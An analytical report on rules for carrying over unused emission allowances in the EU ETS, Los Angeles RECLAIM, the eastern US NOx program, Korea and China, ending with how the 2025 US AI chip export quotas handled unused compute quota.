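Holders in 2013 also had to guess whether governments would keep to the caps they had announced. Suppose an allowance will be worth €30 in ten years if the EU keeps tightening the cap, and €5 if it gives way to industry. A trader who wants a 5% annual return and is certain the EU will keep tightening will pay €18.42. One who thinks the chances are even will pay €10.74, and one who puts the chance of tightening at one in four will pay €6.91.

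Sartor (2012), in *The EU ETS carbon price*, considered the fall in the price a normal reaction to lower demand and fixed supply. He argued that a strong price signal needed, above all, a more credible commitment from governments. The behaviour of oil companies gives his view some indirect support. According to *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve*, several of them tested their investments against a carbon price of €35 or more, although they operated mostly in places with lighter regulation than Europe. This suggests that they took the possibility of a much higher price seriously, though it doesn't prove that they expected a price of €35, because such a figure is partly a precaution.

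The events of 2018 come close to a test of whether expected scarcity raises prices. That year the EU decided to lower the cap faster from 2021 and to strengthen the Market Stability Reserve, a rule under which it auctions fewer allowances when the bank is large and more when it is small. The withheld allowances go into a reserve, and since 2023 those above a set ceiling have become invalid. The price rose from €5.80 in 2017 to €15.50 in 2018, before the reserve began operating in January 2019, because traders had just begun to expect scarcity.

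Economists disagree about which part of the reform raised allowance prices. Quemin and Trotignon find that a rise of this size would occur if firms planned about twelve years ahead and took the new reserve into account, with or without the invalidation rule. Bocklet and colleagues, who model firms with perfect foresight and an 8% discount rate, attribute most of the reform's effect to the faster fall in the cap, which removes 9 billion allowances in the long run. In their model, the reserve by itself only moves emissions to later years. In Quemin and Trotignon's model, the reserve still holds allowances when the system ends, so total emissions fall even if the EU invalidates none.

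Whoever is right, the rise could not have happened without carry-over. Banking protects the price from a mild winter or a bad year for steel, but it also makes today's price move whenever expectations about policy in the 2030s change.

### What the models disagree about

| Model | Yearly return that holders want | How far ahead they look |
|---|---|---|
| Neuhoff and Schopp | 5%, rising to 15% once power companies have enough | Two periods |
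| Quemin and Trotignon, rolling horizon | 3% | About 12 years |
| Quemin and Trotignon, unlimited horizon | About 7% | To the end of the system |
| Bocklet and colleagues | 8% | To the end of the system, with perfect foresight |

The main disagreement is about the 3%. Quemin and Trotignon take it from futures contracts, which implied average rates of 2.4% to 4.1% between 2008 and 2017. Neuhoff and Schopp treat this as the return on an allowance already sold forward, which differs from the return on an unsold one. In their model, the futures price can be well below the price people expect, as long as the difference is too small to attract speculators. Futures prices could then rise by 3% a year even if holders want a 10% return.

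If Neuhoff and Schopp are right about this, 3% is too low a rate for a firm that bears the risk itself, and the firm may be looking further ahead than twelve years. Quemin and Trotignon acknowledge that a short horizon and a high discount rate look much alike as long as the supply of allowances does not react to the bank. Their better fit to yearly prices supports the short horizon, but the period includes only one deep recession and one large reform, which is little evidence for separating the two explanations. Both probably played a part, along with some distrust of governments, and the published estimates do not show how much each contributed.

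The choice still has practical consequences. If holders demand a high return because the bank is too large for power companies, withholding some allowances for a few years raises the price, even if the EU releases them later. Postponement also works if firms have short horizons, because they ignore allowances that return after their planning period ends. Under Bocklet and colleagues' assumptions, postponement has very little effect, and only reducing the total number of allowances makes a lasting difference.

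### The 2023 reform of the cap

In 2023 the EU tightened the cap again. It raised the yearly reduction from 2.2% to 4.3% for 2024–2027 and 4.4% from 2028, and removed 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026. Dubois and colleagues used a model to project the effects up to 2060. In their projection, the carbon price rises quickly from €80 to €120 after the announcement and reaches €160 in 2060. Firms start drawing down their banked allowances in about 2033, ten years earlier than under the old caps.

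The estimated carbon price is on average 40% above the projection without the reform, or 50% above it when the Market Stability Reserve is included. The estimated additional loss of output averages about 0.4%.

Dubois and colleagues also simulated the same yearly caps without banking. In that case, firms pay a low price and emit a great deal in the early years, and emissions reach zero by 2040. With banking, firms anticipate the stricter caps, so they emit less at first and save allowances for later, and emissions are still above zero in 2050. Announcing a stricter cap therefore reduces emissions as soon as firms hear of it. If the model's firms learn of the stricter cap only in 2030, they cannot prepare for it in the years before.

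The estimate of 40% to 50% is based on the assumption that firms know the whole future up to 2060. If firms planned only about twelve years ahead, the price would start lower and then climb more steeply as stricter years came within that horizon. The model also applies the carbon price to every company in the economy, while the real system covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. This difference particularly affects the projected loss of output. The estimate is best read as the effect of the reform under full foresight, not as a forecast of allowance prices.

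### Old surpluses and later caps

Critics of unlimited carry-over object that it adds one period's excess supply to the next, as happened with the 1.75 billion allowances that firms brought into 2013. When EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on the reserve in 2015, the Latvian Presidency (2015), which chaired the governments' side, stated that the surplus had significantly weakened the carbon price and would probably persist beyond 2020. Had the allowances expired, as earlier allowances did in 2008, firms could not have used them to emit more than the later caps.

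A large bank can also let emissions continue under a very strict cap. When Dubois and colleagues simulated a cap that falls almost to zero by 2035, firms kept emitting after that date because they still had allowances from earlier years.

Defenders of carry-over blame a cap that does not adjust. Dubois and colleagues also trace the surplus partly to auctions and free allocation, which did not respond to the recession. On this view, firms that saved allowances used the system as intended, and the government should have issued fewer new ones once it saw demand fall.

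The two-year example supports the defenders. Suppose the slump lasts for both years, the price has dropped to €10, and the government announces in year one that it will issue 80 allowances in year two instead of 90. If firms may bank, they start saving allowances immediately, and the price returns to €20 in both years. If they may not bank, the price stays at €10 in year one and jumps to €30 in year two. Carry-over lets a late correction take effect early, which is useful to a government that always learns about a surplus after the event.

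But the defence works only if the government does correct the cap and people believe that it will. The European surplus began to build up in 2009, and the reserve started in 2019. For most of that time, firms could carry forward any number of allowances, and the cap did not adjust to the number they carried. The criticism fairly describes those years, although it is an objection to combining unlimited carry-over with a cap that doesn't adjust, rather than to carry-over alone.

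A third option, between expiry and full carry-over, is to reduce the number of banked allowances slightly each year. Dubois and colleagues tested a rule under which 100 allowances banked for a year become 99. A holder who wants a 5% return would then need the price to rise by about 6.1%, so firms would bank less. The simulated results were very close to those with the Market Stability Reserve. Dubois and colleagues still see an advantage in the reserve, because it changes the number of new allowances without affecting those that firms have already bought.

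### The bank today and the proposals of 2026

The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the latest official count: 1,023,494,202 allowances at the end of 2025, down from 1,148,049,585 a year earlier and about half the 2013 peak. But emissions have fallen too. Sandbag estimates them at 1,139 million tonnes for 2025, so the bank would still cover almost eleven months of emissions, about as long as the 1.75 billion allowances would have lasted at the end of 2012. The price was much higher by 2022, so the size of the bank relative to emissions cannot have been what kept the price low ten years earlier. Some of the price difference is due to expensive gas, which made coal more attractive to power companies.

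Sandbag's *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026) gives a larger surplus, 1,902 million, because it includes allowances that could still reach the market. Besides 874 million in circulation, it counts 486 million set aside for new plants, 400 million in the Market Stability Reserve and some smaller amounts. The Commission's figure legally determines how many allowances the EU withholds from auctions. When the bank is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the EU withholds the excess over 833 million, which is 190 million for the twelve months from September 2026. In Dubois and colleagues' simulation, where firms bank knowing exactly how scarce allowances will become, the bank took about 14 years to fall below 833 million. The actual bank is already much closer to that level.

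Invalidation has become the most disputed part of the system. By the end of 2024 the EU had invalidated 3.2 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop the practice and keep the allowances in the reserve for times of shortage. Governments and Parliament instead provisionally agreed on 20 October to continue invalidation but raise the ceiling from 400 million to 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the agreement on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, according to *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* on Votemap, a website that compiles Parliament's voting records.

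The higher ceiling would matter almost at once. The reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January 2026 and, at the Commission's published rates, will take in about 247 million during the year. The EU would invalidate all 247 million under the old ceiling but none under the new ceiling of 700 million, because the reserve would hold only about 647 million. Neither rule affects the allowances in firms' own accounts.

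A broader proposal followed on 17 July. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to slow the yearly reduction in the cap to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040. When the bank of unused allowances is large, the EU withholds 24% of it each year. The proposal would lower that share to 12%, as existing rules already foresee after 2030. Governments and Parliament still have to negotiate the plan. Dubois and colleagues simulated a similar change, with the cap falling by 2.2% a year from 2031. Firms in their model cut emissions less and kept banked allowances longer, starting before 2031, as soon as they knew that later caps would be looser.

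## Carry-over rules in other permit markets: Los Angeles, the eastern United States, Korea and China

The EU let all unused allowances expire in 2008 and let firms carry all of them over in 2013. Regulators elsewhere have written rules that fall between these extremes. Los Angeles gave its permits one-year lives but staggered the expiry dates. States in the eastern United States let firms bank as many permits as they liked, but discounted banked permits when firms used large numbers of them. South Korea and China let a firm carry over more permits if it had sold more.

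The two American markets cover nitrogen oxides, which form smog in hot, sunny weather. The summer in which a plant emits them matters a good deal, so regulators had a stronger reason to restrict banking than they would have for carbon dioxide.

### Los Angeles: credits that lasted one year

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) opened in 1994 with 353 refineries, power plants and factories in the Los Angeles area. The regional air regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, designed it to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions from 105 tons a day to 27 by 2003. According to the district's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), a RECLAIM credit covers one pound of emissions in one compliance year and expires when that year ends.

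The District randomly assigned each facility to one of two cycles. Cycle 1 credits run from January to December and Cycle 2 credits from July to June, and any facility may use either kind. The District staggered the cycles to keep the market liquid and to avoid the price swings that come when all credits expire on the same day. Wyman (2007), in *RECLAIM*, lists this overlap as the only exception to a general ban on banking.

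Suppose a refinery holds 10 tons of Cycle 2 credits that expire in June 2000. It can use them for its emissions from January to June and keep 10 tons of Cycle 1 credits for the autumn. By trading between cycles it can repeat this every six months, but only for as much as it emits in each half-year, so a large surplus still expires.

RECLAIM began with a very large surplus. The District had based allocations on peak production before a recession, to give industry room to recover. In 1994 it issued credits for 41,428 tons, and facilities emitted 25,314 tons. Credits for the other 16,114 tons expired, except for those the overlap kept valid for a few more months. Credits for the current year cost less than $500 a ton through 1997, and many operators bought them instead of installing pollution controls.

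Meanwhile the yearly allocation was shrinking towards 12,395 tons in 2003. Emissions fell more slowly, and by 1999 they had nearly caught up with the supply of credits. The average prices per ton then moved as follows:

| Credit valid for | Traded in 1999 | Traded in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $1,827 | $15,377 |
| 2000 | $4,284 | Over $45,000 |

The District's covering letter gives the last figure as about $39,000. By either figure, the price rose at least ninefold within a year and far exceeded $15,000, the level at which the rules required the District to review the program.

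California had recently deregulated its electricity market, and in the summer of 2000 high demand brought old boilers without pollution controls back into use. Power producers had received about 14% of that year's credits. Of the credits sold for money, they bought 67% of those that expired in December 2000 and 60% of those that expired in June. That year they spent $111.7 million of the $177.2 million that all buyers paid for nitrogen oxide credits.

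### How much a bank would have helped in 2000

The 1999 column of the table shows prices before the electricity crisis, when a credit for 2000 cost more than twice as much as a credit for 1999. Banking would have narrowed this gap.

But a ban on banking does not cause a price spike by itself. RECLAIM also has a market for sulphur oxides, with the same one-year credits and two cycles. Average prices stayed between $1,500 and $3,000 a ton from 1996 to 2000. The power companies, whose demand had used up the supply of nitrogen oxide credits, did not take part in the sulphur oxide market.

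Nitrogen oxide credits were also becoming expensive before the summer. On 26 May 2000 they traded above $6.25 a pound, or $12,500 a ton, and prices were in many cases approaching the cost of pollution controls, according to Pollution Online's *NOx Credits at All-time High* (2000). A year later the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that firms that had installed controls early were selling spare credits at a large profit, while those that had waited were paying for the delay. The United States Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2002 evaluation of RECLAIM similarly found that most facilities had not acted on the District's warning that emissions would soon reach the supply of credits.

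With banking, the credits left over from 1994 alone would have covered nearly three times the 5,700 tons that power producers bought in 2000. The early price would also have been well above $500, because firms could have saved credits for a scarcer year, and that would have given some of them a reason to install controls in the 1990s.

Those old credits would also have let plants emit far more than the yearly total during a smoggy summer. Most of the 1994 surplus came from generous allocations rather than cleaner plants, so a regulator that allowed banking would probably have had to issue fewer credits at the start.

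Most plausibly, the shrinking supply would have pushed prices up to roughly the cost of emission controls anyway, and the electricity crisis then raised demand faster than firms could install the equipment. Firms had no banked permits to cover the shortfall in the meantime. The published figures do not show how many dollars of the price increase came from each cause.

Holders of spare allowances in Europe could not use them after 2007, and Los Angeles firms that were short of credits in 2000 had no earlier ones to use. RECLAIM had both problems within seven years. Its credits were nearly worthless at first and then spiked in price, much like the €0 and €30 prices in the two-period example.

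In January 2001 the District's staff proposed temporarily taking large power plants out of the market and charging them a fee for excess emissions. The staff also proposed requiring larger facilities to file plans showing how they would comply through 2003. Both measures addressed demand for credits and did not change their one-year life. The companies, brokers and environmental groups that EPA interviewed for its evaluation disagreed about whether banking would suit the program.

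### The eastern United States: two allowances for one ton

Regulators in the northeastern states wanted the benefits of banking, but they feared that power companies would save allowances in cool years and use them all in a hot one, when demand for air conditioning is high and smog is at its worst. They therefore adopted progressive flow control, which makes banked allowances worth less when firms hold a great many of them.

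The rule first applied in a regional program from 1999 to 2002, then in its larger successor, the NOx Budget Trading Program, which grew to cover 20 states and the District of Columbia. Each allowance covered one ton of nitrogen oxides emitted between May and September. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains that the rule takes effect when the bank exceeds 10% of the next season's total budget. The states chose 10% after estimating how much extra coal, oil and gas power they might need if nuclear plants were out of service.

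Once the bank passes that limit, EPA divides 10% of the budget by the number of banked allowances to find the share of its banked allowances that each firm may use at full value. Beyond that share, a firm must surrender two banked allowances for each ton. Allowances issued for the current season always count in full, as does any banked allowance that a firm sells instead of using.

EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program Report* on the 2007 season gives the calculation for 2008:

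| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget for 2008 | 527,501 allowances |
| Bank after the 2007 season | 236,584 allowances |
| Bank as a share of the budget | 44.8%, so the rule applies |
| 10% of the budget divided by the bank | 52,750 ÷ 236,584 = 0.22 |
| A firm's 1,000 banked allowances, used at full value | 220, covering 220 tons |
| The other 780, used two for one | Covering 390 tons |
| Total | 610 tons |

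The rule discourages a spike in emissions but does not prevent one. If firms had used the whole bank in 2008, it would have covered about 144,700 tons. Emissions could then have exceeded the budget by 27%, compared with 45% without the rule.

That did not happen. Emissions in the 2008 season were 9% below the cap, according to EPA's review, *The NOx Budget Trading Program*. The discount required firms to surrender only 1,329 extra allowances, out of 482,476 that EPA deducted, and the bank grew to 273,208 allowances, about half of one year's budget.

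This growth is consistent with flow control, which penalizes firms for using banked allowances but not for holding them, so firms that can wait have a reason to do so. As the bank grows, the share of banked allowances that firms can use at full value falls. In the earlier program, that share fell from 50% in 2000 to 27% in 2002.

Firms surrendered 26,505 allowances at the two-for-one rate during those three years, even though total emissions were below the budget every season. EPA attributed about 90% of them to the change of program, because the states were about to retire all old allowances. Most states gave firms some new allowances in return, but none counted allowances from 1999, Pennsylvania also excluded those from 2000, and Maryland excluded all banked allowances. Firms could either use the excluded allowances at half value or lose them.

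Firms used their 1999 allowances, and by the end of 2002 only 566 remained for the authorities to retire. This shows how a discount differs from an expiry date. Spare first-period European allowances became worthless when they expired, but a spare allowance under flow control still covered half a ton. Its price should therefore not have fallen below half that of a current allowance as long as some firms needed more.

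The actual difference was smaller, with banked allowances selling for an average of $150 to $250 less than current ones between 2000 and 2002. In EPA's example, a current allowance costs $1,000. A firm that needs one more ton and has two banked allowances would waste money by surrendering both, because it can sell them for $1,500 to $1,700, buy a current allowance and keep at least $500.

Excluding allowances that were about to become useless, EPA counted 55 cases in which firms did so anyway. The median case involved six allowances, which suggests that many firms did not think the trade worth the trouble. Industrial plants produced almost 6% of emissions but accounted for about a quarter of these surrenders. A power company could shift allowances among its plants to avoid the discount, whereas most industrial owners had a single plant and little experience of trading.

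Flow control also made banking harder to plan. The discount depended on how much all firms had saved, and each firm learned that total only after deciding how much to save itself. Critics also objected that a seasonal rule does nothing about emissions on the hottest days. EPA concluded that flow control had little effect on emissions or the market. Firms never tried to use a large part of the bank at once, so the rule was not tested in the situation its designers had feared.

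EPA dropped flow control in 2009, when a new program replaced the old one, and carried 275,367 unused allowances into the new program at full value with no time limit. Firms had expected this, and EPA thinks the expectation encouraged them to save more allowances in 2007. Trading between unrelated companies fell from about 247,000 allowances in 2007 to 131,000 in 2008, but EPA attributes much of that decline to a lawsuit over the new program.

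### Korea: firms had to sell in order to save

South Korea opened its carbon market in 2015. Firms with spare allowances soon began keeping them, and firms that needed allowances had trouble finding sellers. In 2018 the government offered 5.5 million allowances from its reserve to increase supply before the deadline for covering 2017 emissions, and firms bought 4.7 million of them.

The government also restricted carry-over. It tied the number of allowances a firm could keep to its net sales, meaning the number it had sold minus the number it had bought. ICAP's *Compare ETS*, a database run by an international forum of governments with carbon markets, gives most of the successive limits. With a limit of twice net sales, a firm with 90 spare allowances can sell 30 and keep 60. The last column shows the smallest share of its surplus that a firm had to sell to save the rest:

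| Allowances for | Carry-over limit | Share to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 × net sales | 25% |
| 2019 | 2 × net sales | 33% |
| 2020 | 1 × net sales | 50% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 2 × net sales | 33% |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1 × net sales, later 3 × | 50%, later 25% |
| 2025 | 1 × net sales, later 3 ×, then 5 × | 50%, later 25%, then 17% |
| 2026 | 6 × net sales | 14% |
| 2030 | 10 × net sales | 9% |

For the first three years, a firm could instead carry over a fixed amount if that was higher. For a large company this was 75,000 allowances from 2018, 50,000 from 2019 and 25,000 from 2020.

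The rule works well for a single firm but can fail for the market as a whole, because every sale needs a buyer. Suppose some firms have 100 spare allowances between them and the others need 20. If the limit equals net sales, the first group can sell 20 and keep 20, and the other 60 expire. If the limit is three times net sales, 20 expire. Firms can keep all 80 unsold allowances only if the limit is at least four times net sales. When the market's surplus is large, a tight limit has much the same effect as an expiry date, and holders compete for the few buyers.

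The Korean price fell accordingly. One of the conditions for government intervention is a monthly average price below 60% of the average for the previous two years. The government set a temporary price floor of 12,900 won ($9.47) a ton in April 2021, another of 9,450 won that June, and a third of 7,020 won in July 2023.

The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry blamed the carry-over limit. It argued that firms rushed to sell because they feared their allowances would expire, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Stabilize the Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading Market*. The chamber speaks for companies that would gain from a looser rule, but the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government-funded research institute, came to a similar conclusion. Prices had fallen even though Korea had made its climate targets much stricter. KDI traces the fall to the restriction, which it dates to 2017,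 in Asia Business Daily's *Emission Allowance Carryover Restrictions Should Be Gradually Eased*. Firms were buying cheap allowances instead of investing in cleaner equipment.

In Europe in 2018, stricter future rules had raised the current price at once. Korea's limit weakened that effect.

A surplus of allowances also weakened the price. The pandemic had reduced emissions, and the government had issued too many allowances. In 2023 covered firms emitted 549.9 million tonnes, about 6% less than that year's cap of 584.5 million. ICAP reports that in 2024 the government found an error in the energy statistics it had used to set allocations. With a surplus of this size the price would have been weak under any rule, but the limit weakened it further by closing off the main alternative to selling.

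The rule also did not create an active market. In February 2025, S&P Global's *South Korea expands ETS to enhance market effectiveness* (2025) still described trading volumes as low, and the government was considering cancelling an auction because of oversupply. The rule made firms sell allowances but gave no one a reason to buy them. Financial firms could have bought and held the surplus, but Korea admitted them only in 2021 and at first limited each to 200,000 allowances. Even after Korea raised the limit to 1 million, the 21 firms approved by the end of 2025 could together hold less than 4% of a year's cap.

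The government has loosened the limit in steps. It raised the limit from one to three times net sales for 2023–2025 allowances, as part of a package to attract more traders, Argus Media reported. In December 2024, the environment ministry agreed to raise it to five times after strong requests from companies, according to Asia Business Daily. From 2026 the multiple rises by one each year, and firms that are short of allowances no longer need net sales to carry any over. Dropping that requirement may matter more than raising the multiple, because a steelmaker that expects to be short in 2029 can buy allowances in 2026 and keep them.

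Prices have since recovered. The 2025 allowance rose from 8,580 won in August 2025 to 12,750 won on 12 February 2026, according to Eco-Business' *South Korea carbon prices jump nearly 50 per cent*. Fudan University's *Carbon Price Index* for September 2026 reports that the Korean price rose from $17.94 to $21.02 in August 2026. Looser carry-over probably contributed, but Korea also cut its five-year cap for 2026–2030 by 16% and announced a reserve of 85 million allowances to stabilize the market.

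### China: a fixed amount plus one and a half times net sales

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, is the largest in the world by emissions covered. For its first three compliance periods, firms could bank allowances without limit. By 2024 the market had too many allowances. In July the environment ministry published draft rules intended to leave it with a "slight shortage", according to Bloomberg Law's *China's New Carbon Market Rules Aim to Reduce Oversupply* (2024). The rules would end borrowing and introduce a carry-over limit similar to Korea's. S&P Global explained that the limit would reward companies for selling allowances instead of hoarding them.

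ICAP's *China releases allocation plan for power sector for 2023 and 2024* gives the final rule of October 2024. Each power company may carry over:

10,000 tonnes + 1.5 × net sales from 2019 to 2024

The draft did not include the 10,000 tonnes, an addition that mainly helps small companies by letting them keep a modest surplus without trading. When steel, cement and aluminium producers joined the market, the ministry gave them the same formula with a fixed amount of 100,000 tonnes. ICAP says the aim is to prevent hoarding that could distort prices or leave little trading.

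A power company with 500,000 spare allowances and net sales of 200,000 so far would have a carry-over limit of 10,000 + 1.5 × 200,000, or 310,000, so 190,000 allowances would expire if it sold no more. It could avoid this by selling another 76,000, because each sale reduces its surplus by one and raises its limit by 1.5. It would then have 424,000 left, and its limit would be 10,000 + 1.5 × 276,000, which is also 424,000.

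A company in this position will accept a low price. If it expects allowances to cost 80 yuan next year and sells one today for 60 yuan, it receives the 60 yuan and also saves 1.5 allowances that it expects to be worth 120 yuan. It gains from selling at almost any price until it reaches its limit. If many companies are in this position and few need to buy, the price has to fall.

Several rules limited demand for allowances in China. Only companies with obligations under the market could trade, so banks could not buy and hold the surplus. The rules also capped a coal plant's shortfall at 20% of its emissions, and for 2024 the new sectors received allowances equal to their emissions.

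The price still rose at first. The daily average reached a record 105.65 yuan on 13 November 2024, a month after the ministry published the rule, and was still 97.74 yuan on 27 December, according to S&P Global. Caixin's *China Carbon Watch* (2025) points to the deadline. Companies had just over two months to work out their balances for 2023 and surrender allowances by 31 December, the shortest time since the market opened. Holders of old allowances were in no hurry to sell, because they could still use them for 2024 emissions a year later.

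The average price fell by 26%, from 96.02 yuan in 2024 (according to LSEG, a financial data company) to 70.78 yuan in 2025 (according to ICAP). LSEG had predicted a decline, partly because of the carry-over policy. The timing is consistent with that policy, since companies with too many old allowances now had a reason to sell before the end-of-year deadline. But the new sectors had joined without adding any real demand, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to carry-over.

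In 2026 the price returned to about its 2024 level. The figures for July and August come from the Fudan index mentioned above and those for September and October from its November 2026 edition, which appeared two days before the end of October:

| 2026 | Average closing price (yuan) | Average daily volume (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| July | 89.95 | 0.75 |
| August | 98.12 | 0.96 |
| September | 95.26 | 1.47 |
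| October | 97.07 | 2.62 |

One would expect a temporary fall if the rule had forced a single large release of old allowances. But the recovery could have another cause. For 2025 emissions, steel, cement and aluminium producers can be short of allowances for the first time, though by no more than 3%.

Trading volume still depends heavily on the time of year. Average daily volume in October was almost 3.1 million tonnes, more than twice September's, according to Yicai's monthly carbon market report (2026), which attributes the rise partly to the approaching deadline. Liu (2026), in a Yicai report on China's carbon markets, calls this pattern "tidal" trading and counts it among the market's structural problems. The carry-over limit may add to it, because a company learns the exact size of its surplus only late in the year and then has to sell before the surplus expires.

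### The four rules compared

The rules treat the same surplus differently. A firm with 100 spare allowances in Los Angeles could sell them or let most of them expire. In the eastern United States it could keep all 100. At the 2008 rate they would later cover 61 tons, or 100 tons if the firm sold them to others that could use them in full. Under Korea's tightest limit it had to sell 50 to keep 50. In China, ignoring the fixed amount, it has to sell 40 to keep 60.

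Of the four markets' rules, only Korea's and China's limits aim directly at hoarding, and they do make firms with a surplus sell. Their weakness is that they put the most pressure on firms to sell when allowances are already plentiful, because most firms are then over the limit and few need to buy. Flow control lowers the price less because a discounted allowance keeps at least part of its value, but it leaves the banked allowances in place.

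| Rule | Hoarding | Price at the deadline | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: one-year credits in two overlapping cycles | Hardly possible beyond six months | Under $500 a ton in the early surplus years, over $45,000 in the shortage of 2000 | Active throughout, with very heavy spending in 2000 |
| Eastern United States: two for one on part of a large bank | Not reduced; the bank reached half a year's budget | Little effect overall; banked allowances $150–250 cheaper | High until a lawsuit unsettled the market in 2008 |
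| Korea: a multiple of net sales | Firms with a surplus sell more, but may not find buyers | Pushed down in a general surplus; price floors in 2021 and 2023 | More selling under threat of expiry, but still low in early 2025 |
| China: a fixed amount plus 1.5 × net sales | Same incentive to sell, with small surpluses exempt | Record high in late 2024, before the limit took hold; 26% lower on average in 2025 | Still concentrated in the months before the deadline |

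## Carry-over in quotas for computing power that governments and computing centres have set

In January 2025 the United States government set quotas for most of the world on the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. These quotas had several carry-over rules, whereas the carbon and smog markets described so far each had one main rule. Some unused quota stayed available for up to three years, some lapsed every 31 December, and export licences generally expired after one year. The government dropped the quotas in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. They are therefore a detailed example of how to write a compute entitlement (a right to use, own or build a stated amount of AI computing power), but they provide no evidence of how buyers respond to one.

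### What the quotas covered

The rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. The bureau wanted the largest clusters of AI chips to be in countries where rivals were unlikely to steal or divert them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added the industrial aim of keeping the technology from moving offshore and having the world's AI run on American systems.

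The framework divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use within that group without a licence. The bureau would normally refuse licences for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The quotas applied to the rest of the world.

The bureau measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the bureau wrote the rule, has a TPP of about 15,800. The main limits were:

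| Who | Limit | What happened to unused room |
|---|---|---|
| An approved national data-centre operator | A ceiling on installed chips in each country, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027 | Stayed available |
| A country as a whole | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | Stayed available, but any buyer in the country could take it |
| A small buyer | 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | Lapsed on 31 December |
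| The holder of an export licence | The amount on the licence | Generally lapsed after one year |

Measured in H100s, the operator's ceiling rose from about 40,000 chips to 320,000. The limit was about 50,000 chips for a country and about 1,700 for a small buyer.

### The rising ceiling for approved operators

An operator outside the partner group could apply to become a "national validated end user". It had to meet strict security and ownership conditions, including a ban on windows in server rooms, and needed a separate approval for each country. An approved operator received its own ceiling, which didn't count against the country's 790 million TPP. Five approved operators in one country could therefore have had more than 25 billion TPP in their data centres there by 2027.

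The bureau defined the ceiling as "permitted cumulative installed base during a given quarter". An operator could own chips up to that total, regardless of when it bought them. Suppose an operator installs 400 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, when the ceiling is 633 million. It has 233 million unused. In the second quarter the ceiling rises to 949.5 million, so the operator may add 549.5 million. Without carry-over, it could add only the quarter's increase of 316.5 million.

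The table follows an operator that installs 400 million TPP in the first quarter and then waits. The last column shows a hypothetical rule under which the room not used in each quarter lapses:

| Quarter | Ceiling (million TPP) | Could add under the rule as written | Could add if unused room lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 549.5 | 316.5 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 866 | 316.5 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 1,182.5 | 316.5 |
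| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 1,499 | 316.5 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 2,290.25 | 791.25 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 3,081.5 | 791.25 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 3,872.75 | 791.25 |
| 2027 Q1 | 5,064 | 4,664 | 791.25 |

This is unlimited banking without borrowing, as in the EU ETS since 2008. An operator could postpone purchases indefinitely but could not exceed the current ceiling by promising to stay below a later one.

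A firm that saves an emission allowance can later emit more than that year's cap, as European firms could after 2012, but an operator that saves room under a ceiling on installed chips can never exceed the ceiling in force at the time. If it waits until 2027 to buy chips, it reaches 5,064 million TPP, the same as an operator that bought chips every quarter. The regulator therefore has much less to fear from carry-over than it would with carbon, apart from a sudden jump in one operator's capacity.

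An operator that waits also loses the computing time that earlier chips would have provided, because the rule carried over the right to own chips but not that time. An operator that keeps its fleet at the ceiling throughout 2025 has 4,431 million TPP-quarters of capacity available over the four quarters. One that installs everything at the start of the fourth quarter has 1,582.5 million, or 36% as much.

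This loss gives operators a reason to buy early even when their room doesn't expire, and they would have a stronger one if it did. An operator with no immediate use for another 233 million TPP would then have to buy the chips in the first quarter or lose the room for good. The framework had no mechanism for selling spare room, unlike the compute permit markets that some researchers have proposed. In Korea, the threat of expiry pushed firms to sell allowances they might have kept, but operators who couldn't sell their room would have been pushed to stock up on chips instead.

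Chips that failed, or that an operator lost, damaged, moved elsewhere or resold, stopped counting towards the ceiling. An operator at its limit could therefore replace a worn-out chip with a new one of equal TPP. Emission allowances have no equivalent rule, because a firm can use each allowance only once. The clause suits a limit on what an operator owns at any moment, but it depends on good records. The bureau required approved operators to report their chips twice a year, including those lost or resold.

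### One cap for a whole country

Buyers without that approval shared the 790 million TPP for their country. The bureau gave every country in this group the same amount, so India had the same cap as Malta. It could double the cap for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The bureau would normally approve licence applications until a country reached its cap, and would refuse them after that.

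The regulation set one total for three years. If a country received licences for 500 million TPP in 2025, it had 290 million left for 2026 and 2027 together.

The explanatory preamble was less clear. One passage describes the 790 million as a cumulative maximum for the whole period, but according to another, the bureau would add up the TPP licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year". If the count had reset every January, the country in the example could have received another 790 million in 2026 and again in 2027, for a total of 2,080 million. The cumulative reading is better because the regulation itself, which is the binding text, counts licences "cumulatively beginning in 2025". But a buyer planning a large data centre would have wanted the bureau to confirm it.

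Carry-over also worked differently for a country than for a single operator. Suppose a Brazilian bank wants 100 million TPP but would prefer to wait for next year's chips. Brazil's unused quota carries over, but other Brazilian companies may use it before the bank does. A firm in the EU carbon market keeps its unused allowances in its own account, where other firms can't use them.

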